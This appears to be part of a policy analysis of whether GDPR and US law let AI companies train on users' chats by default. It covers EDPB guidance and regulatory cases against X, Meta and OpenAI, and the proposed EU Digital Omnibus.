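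Article 25 of the GDPR requires companies, by default, to process only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose. The rule covers how much data they collect, how far they process it, how long they keep it and who can see it.

How far Article 25 restricts the training default depends on what counts as a "purpose". A company doesn't need to train on a chat to answer a question about a rash, but if it lists improving its models as a separate purpose, it can argue that chats are necessary for that. On this reading, Article 25 would hardly restrict the training default, because a company could justify almost any default by adding a purpose. The article could still limit the details, for example by requiring a company to show why it needs every eligible chat rather than a sample, or why it keeps chats for five years.

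The article is stricter about publication. By default, companies may not make personal data accessible to an indefinite number of people without intervention by the person whose data it is. This rule is directly relevant to Grok's share button, which also opened chats to search engines. X could argue that tapping "Share" was an intervention, but users who thought they were sending a link to a colleague did not intend to make their chats searchable.

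### What the European regulators ask of companies

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, gave its view of AI training in December 2024. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* confirms that the GDPR ranks no legal ground above another, so companies don't have to try consent first. The opinion then goes through the three steps.

The interest is the easy part, since the EDPB gives developing a conversational agent as an example of a legitimate one.

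Necessity is harder to establish, because the company has to show that no less intrusive method would work as well. Regulators should also look closely at the amount of personal data involved. For chat training, the obvious alternative is to use only volunteers' chats. A company's best argument against this is that volunteers are unrepresentative, though the strongest reply is that Anthropic managed for years without training on chats by default.

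The balancing test depends heavily on what people can reasonably expect. The EDPB warns that mentioning training in a privacy policy doesn't by itself create that expectation. Companies have a weak case on this point, since most of the weekly chatbot users surveyed in Britain didn't know that companies could train on their chats. The EDPB also cites a 2023 judgment in which the Court of Justice doubted that "product improvement" could justify Meta's large-scale use of data its users didn't expect it to use. However, that case concerned data Meta had gathered from other websites and apps, whereas people who type into a chatbot at least know they are giving its maker information.

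If people's interests outweigh the company's, the company can add safeguards. The EDPB suggests waiting a reasonable period between collecting data and using it, running an email or media campaign, and offering an unconditional opt-out from the outset. The training switch therefore helps the company legally justify training on data from everyone who doesn't opt out. By that reasoning, a switch that few people know about should do less to justify training, though the EDPB doesn't say this.

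Regulators can respond to unlawful training with a fine, a temporary ban, or an order to erase the data or even the model. But if the company can show that the model is anonymous, meaning nobody can realistically extract personal data from it, the European Data Protection Board thinks the earlier breach shouldn't affect the model's later use. This gives companies some reason to train a model before establishing that the training is lawful.

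The EDPB's opinion left most of the judgment to national regulators. *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, counts 16 uses of "case by case" and 161 of "may" or "might" in the opinion. The EDPB also mentions that training might breach the requirement for data protection by default, but does not analyse the issue.

### Four cases in which training stayed on

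Regulators have challenged training defaults several times since 2023. In the four best-known cases, the companies changed what they told people or when training started, but left it on by default for adults.

| Case | Default | Notice and ways to refuse | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI in Italy, from 2023 | Stayed on | Clearer notice and an objection form | ChatGPT unavailable for about four weeks |
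| X in Ireland, 2024 | Stayed on | No change from the settlement | X gave up about three months of posts |
| Meta in Brazil, 2024 | Stayed on for adults | Direct notices and a simpler form | Delay of a few months |
| Meta in the EU, 2024 to 2025 | Stayed on for adults | Longer notice and an easier form | Delay of about a year |

### Ireland and X

On 7 May 2024, X began using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, the Irish High Court heard that August. X did not offer them an opt-out setting until 16 July, ten weeks later, and at first only some users had it.

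The Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises X for the whole EU, asked the court for an urgent order. X agreed within days to stop using posts it had collected from Europeans between 7 May and 1 August, and in September it made that promise permanent. The regulator then dropped the case.

The settlement removed one batch of data from training, but it didn't require X to ask people first, and the setting remained an opt-out. The privacy group noyb, which had filed complaints against X in nine countries, objected that the regulator was arguing about safeguards rather than whether the training was legal. The regulator did ask the EDPB about the legal question on the day it settled, which led to Opinion 28/2024. EDRi's *The EDPB’s Rorschach Test* (2025) reports that this request followed noyb's complaints against Meta, X and others. In April 2025 the regulator opened a formal inquiry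 into whether X had lawfully trained Grok on Europeans' posts.

### Meta's objection form and the Cologne court

Meta had planned to start training on Europeans' public posts in June 2024, but postponed after noyb complained in eleven countries and the Irish regulator asked it to wait. In April 2025 it announced that training would start on 27 May, using adults' public posts and comments on Facebook and Instagram and the questions people ask Meta AI.

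Meta's users could refuse the training through an online objection form. The 2024 version required them to explain how the training affected them, which follows the wording of Article 21 of the GDPR but discourages people who simply don't want their data used. The Irish regulator noted in May 2025 that Meta had made the form easier to use, given people longer notice and added measures to remove identifying details. Meta notified users of the plan in its apps or by email, according to Mondaq.

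People had to submit the form by 26 May to keep their past posts out of the training data, according to *German Court Permits Meta to Use Public User Data for AI Training*, a summary by the aggregator Particle.news. Someone who objected in June could still protect later posts, but Meta could already have trained on ten years of earlier ones.

A consumer association in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia tried to stop Meta's plan to train AI on user data. It sent Meta a warning letter on 30 April and applied for an injunction on 12 May, as heise online's *Urgent decision* reports. The Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused the injunction on 23 May. It held that Meta was pursuing a legitimate end and could train "even without the consent of those affected", according to The Express Tribune's *Germany backs Meta's plans for AI data usage* (2025). The court also found no breach of the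 Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law that restricts how the largest platforms combine data from different services.

The law firm Freshfields (2025) calls the decision convincing. But MLex's *Meta can use public users' data for AI training, German court says* (2025) notes that the court made only a preliminary and summary assessment, and noyb's *Meta AI* (2025) stresses that the final decision is left to the main proceedings.

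The reasoning also fits public posts much better than private chats. The court gave weight to the fact that search engines could already find the posts and that users could make them private. For users' own health details, it could rely on the GDPR's exception for information that people have clearly made public themselves. None of this applies to someone who asks an assistant about a rash. OpenAI and Anthropic can cite the court's view that AI training is a legitimate interest, but they would have to pass the balancing test on other facts.

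Hamburg's data protection authority had planned to bar Meta from training on Germans' data for at least three months, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). It dropped the plan a few days after the ruling.

Meta kept training on user data by default in Europe, but it gave Europeans a form to object to the use of their own data. American users still have no general way to refuse. This difference is probably the clearest effect of European law on training so far.

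### Brazil and Meta

Brazil's data protection law resembles the GDPR and also recognises legitimate interest. On 2 July 2024 the country's regulator, the ANPD, ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' data under a privacy policy that had taken effect a week earlier, or be fined 50,000 reais a day. It objected that Meta had told people too little, made refusing needlessly hard, relied on legitimate interest for data that could be sensitive, and included children's posts. Meta switched off some of its generative AI tools in Brazil during the dispute.

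At the end of August, the regulator lifted the ban after Meta presented a compliance plan. Meta had to notify users in its apps and by email, simplify the objection form, and wait 30 days after the notices before training. It also had to exclude under-18s' data until the regulator reached a final decision.

The default for adults was the same after the dispute as before, but a regulator got training turned off for teenagers. They were the only group in the four cases for whom this happened.

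### Italy and OpenAI

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The Garante said OpenAI couldn't base training on its contract with users and had to rely on consent or legitimate interest. OpenAI chose legitimate interest. It also made its privacy information more visible, asked users to confirm their age, and added a form that let Europeans object to training. ChatGPT returned in late April. If the Garante had accepted only consent, OpenAI would have had to ask Italian users to opt in to training.

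In December 2024 Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, announced a fine of 15 million euros against OpenAI. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT "without having an adequate legal basis" and had failed to inform users properly, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. The Garante also ordered a six-month information campaign in the Italian media, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025).

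The campaign might have affected people's choices more than the fine. It could have shown whether low awareness is the main reason few people in Italy opt out. But a court in Rome suspended the decision on 21 March 2025, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), and annulled it a year later, so the campaign probably never ran.

The court ruled on procedural grounds on 18 March 2026. PPC Land explains that it found Italy had no right to judge OpenAI. When a company has its European base in one EU country, that country's regulator normally leads, and OpenAI had set up its base in Ireland in early 2024, before the Garante reached its decision. The court did not decide whether the training had been lawful.

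PPC Land calls this the only GDPR fine ever imposed on a generative AI launch, but in 2025 the Garante fined the developer of Replika, a companion chatbot, 5 million euros. Still, no European regulator has ordered a large AI company to turn off training by default and had the order survive.

### The United States

The United States has no general rule on training defaults. A company may train on consumer chats unless doing so would break its own promises or a more specific law applies.

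The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces companies' privacy promises through its power to act against unfair or deceptive practices. In February 2024 it warned AI companies that they might break the law if they adopted looser data practices, such as using customers' data for AI training, and told people only through a surreptitious, retroactive change to their terms or privacy policy. The FTC has held this position for two decades. In 2004 it acted against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme, for renting out customers' details after promising not to, and then rewriting its policy to allow it.

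The FTC's warning is about changing a default, not about the default itself. OpenAI reserved the right to train on chats early on, so it had no promise against training to break. Anthropic had made such a promise, so it faced more legal risk when it wanted to start. Its 2025 notice seems designed to avoid that risk, because it told users about the change and applied it to old chats only if they were resumed. Microsoft seems to face more risk for weakening its promise about uploaded files, though the FTC would have to show that it applied the new rule to old files or failed to tell users. The warning isn't a binding rule, and how strictly the FTC enforces it depends on who runs the agency.

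This gives companies an awkward incentive. The less a company promises at the start, the less the FTC can hold it to.

About 20 US states have general privacy laws. Most of these laws let people refuse the sale of their data or its use for targeted ads, but training a company's own model is usually neither. Virginia's law and several others also let companies use data for internal research to improve their products. California's privacy agency considered letting people refuse the use of their data to train some automated systems, then dropped the idea from rules that took effect in January 2026.

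Since July 2026, Connecticut has required companies to state in their privacy notices whether they collect, use or sell personal data to train large language models. This makes the practice easier to discover but does not change the default.

Washington State's My Health My Data Act, in force for most companies since March 2024, could affect the default for chats about health. A company may collect or use a consumer's health data only with consent or as far as necessary to provide what the consumer asked for, and accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent. Answering a question about a rash doesn't require training on it, so if a person in Seattle asks one, the company probably needs their opt-in before training on the chat, unless it has removed enough identifying detail that the law no longer applies. For such chats, Washington's rule may be stricter than any that European regulators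 have enforced.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. One part, in force since July 2026, postponed deadlines in the AI Act. The other part, which would amend the GDPR, isn't law yet.

The Commission proposed a new Article 88c, stating that companies can develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* lists its safeguards, including data minimisation, more transparency and an unconditional right for individuals to object.

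The member states first rejected the article. A compromise text of 15 April 2026 explicitly opposed it, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. By October the idea was back. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Spain, Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia still had objections. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia argued that the GDPR shouldn't single out one technology. Some countries got a reference to the right to object added late in the negotiations.

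The Council, which represents the member states, agreed on its position on 21 October. Its version, now Article 88bis, lets companies train AI on personal data without consent but keeps the balancing test (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). Health data and other sensitive details are allowed in training data only if they end up there incidentally. A company that finds them has to delete them or, if that isn't technically possible, keep them out of the model's answers.

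The Council's text keeps the existing right to object under Article 21, with its conditions. The Commission's proposal would have required companies to offer a simple opt-out from AI training, with no reasons needed. Under the Council's text, companies could keep offering one voluntarily, but they could also return to a form like Meta's in 2024, which asked people to explain why they objected. This may be the most important difference between the two versions for chatbots' default settings.

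Critics focus on the permission itself. In *AI* (2026), noyb calls the text a "digital expropriation" under which AI companies' interests would generally trump users' rights. It argues that the added safeguards already apply, which is right for training based on legitimate interest, where Article 21 has always applied. Its claim that companies could use data with virtually no restrictions goes further than Cornelißen's account, in which they would still have to weigh people's interests. But once a law says AI training can rest on legitimate interest, a regulator would find it much harder to conclude that a training default fails the test.

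noyb also writes that Germany supported the text. Germany in fact voted against it, along with Austria and Estonia, as Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports. Privacy wasn't Germany's main concern, though. It had wanted to exempt some companies from the GDPR altogether.

The European Parliament plans to settle its position in February 2027, after which it can start negotiating with the Council. Its two lead negotiators disagree. Marina Kaljurand, a Social Democrat, said at an event that there could be no compromises on data protection, while the conservative Aura Salla wants real deregulation and argues that Europe won't have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data. Members have proposed more than 1,500 amendments. Until a final text takes effect, companies have to work with the current GDPR and the EDPB's Opinion.

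### What regional differences show about the law

The same product often has different defaults in different places. ChatGPT's use of past chats for memory was opt-in in Europe and on by default for most users elsewhere, and Gmail's smart features are off by default in Europe and Japan. The GDPR may not explain every difference, since OpenAI and Anthropic have their training switches on by default in Europe too, which suggests that the GDPR does not plainly require opt-in for training.

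A simple model of the company's decision helps here. Let $G$ be what a region's chats are worth to the company if it could use all of them, and $\Delta$ the default effect. Let $p$ be the chance that a regulator intervenes against an opt-out default, and $F$ what that would cost in fines, delays and lost models. The company gains from choosing opt-out if

$$\Delta\, G > p\,F$$

The law affects a company's choice of default even if nobody ever enforces it, because companies act on their estimate of the probability of a fine. Under the GDPR, a fine can reach 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, so even a small probability can matter.

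Companies' estimates of legal risk can also change while the law stays the same. LinkedIn and Microsoft's Copilot left Europeans out of AI training in 2024 but had apparently included them by the end of 2025. The GDPR's rules on training hadn't changed, but the European Data Protection Board had confirmed that legitimate interest could cover AI training, and Meta had won a court case in Cologne. The companies had probably left Europeans out because they were cautious about an unclear rule, and included them once it became clearer.

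A company that has seen a regulator stop a competitor may hold back for longer than the law requires. Microsoft still listed Brazil among its excluded countries in December 2025, more than a year after the Brazilian regulator had allowed Meta to resume.

Other differences come from the launch schedule. ChatGPT's first memory feature reached Europe late, and someone comparing the two regions that summer could have mistaken the delay for a protective default. Companies also tend to treat Europe as one block. Switzerland and the United Kingdom are outside the EU but often get its defaults, partly because they have similar laws and partly because one European version is cheaper to maintain than three. Japan is also on Gmail's list, so the GDPR can't be the whole explanation, though Japan's own law on the secrecy of communications may have had the same effect.

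The most convincing evidence that the law affects the default would come from a feature that launched everywhere on the same day and kept different defaults in different regions, followed by a change of law in only one region. The Omnibus may provide something close to that. The Council's article covers operating AI systems as well as developing them, so it could apply to memory. If it becomes law and OpenAI then turns memory on by default for Europeans, legal risk was probably the reason it had been off.
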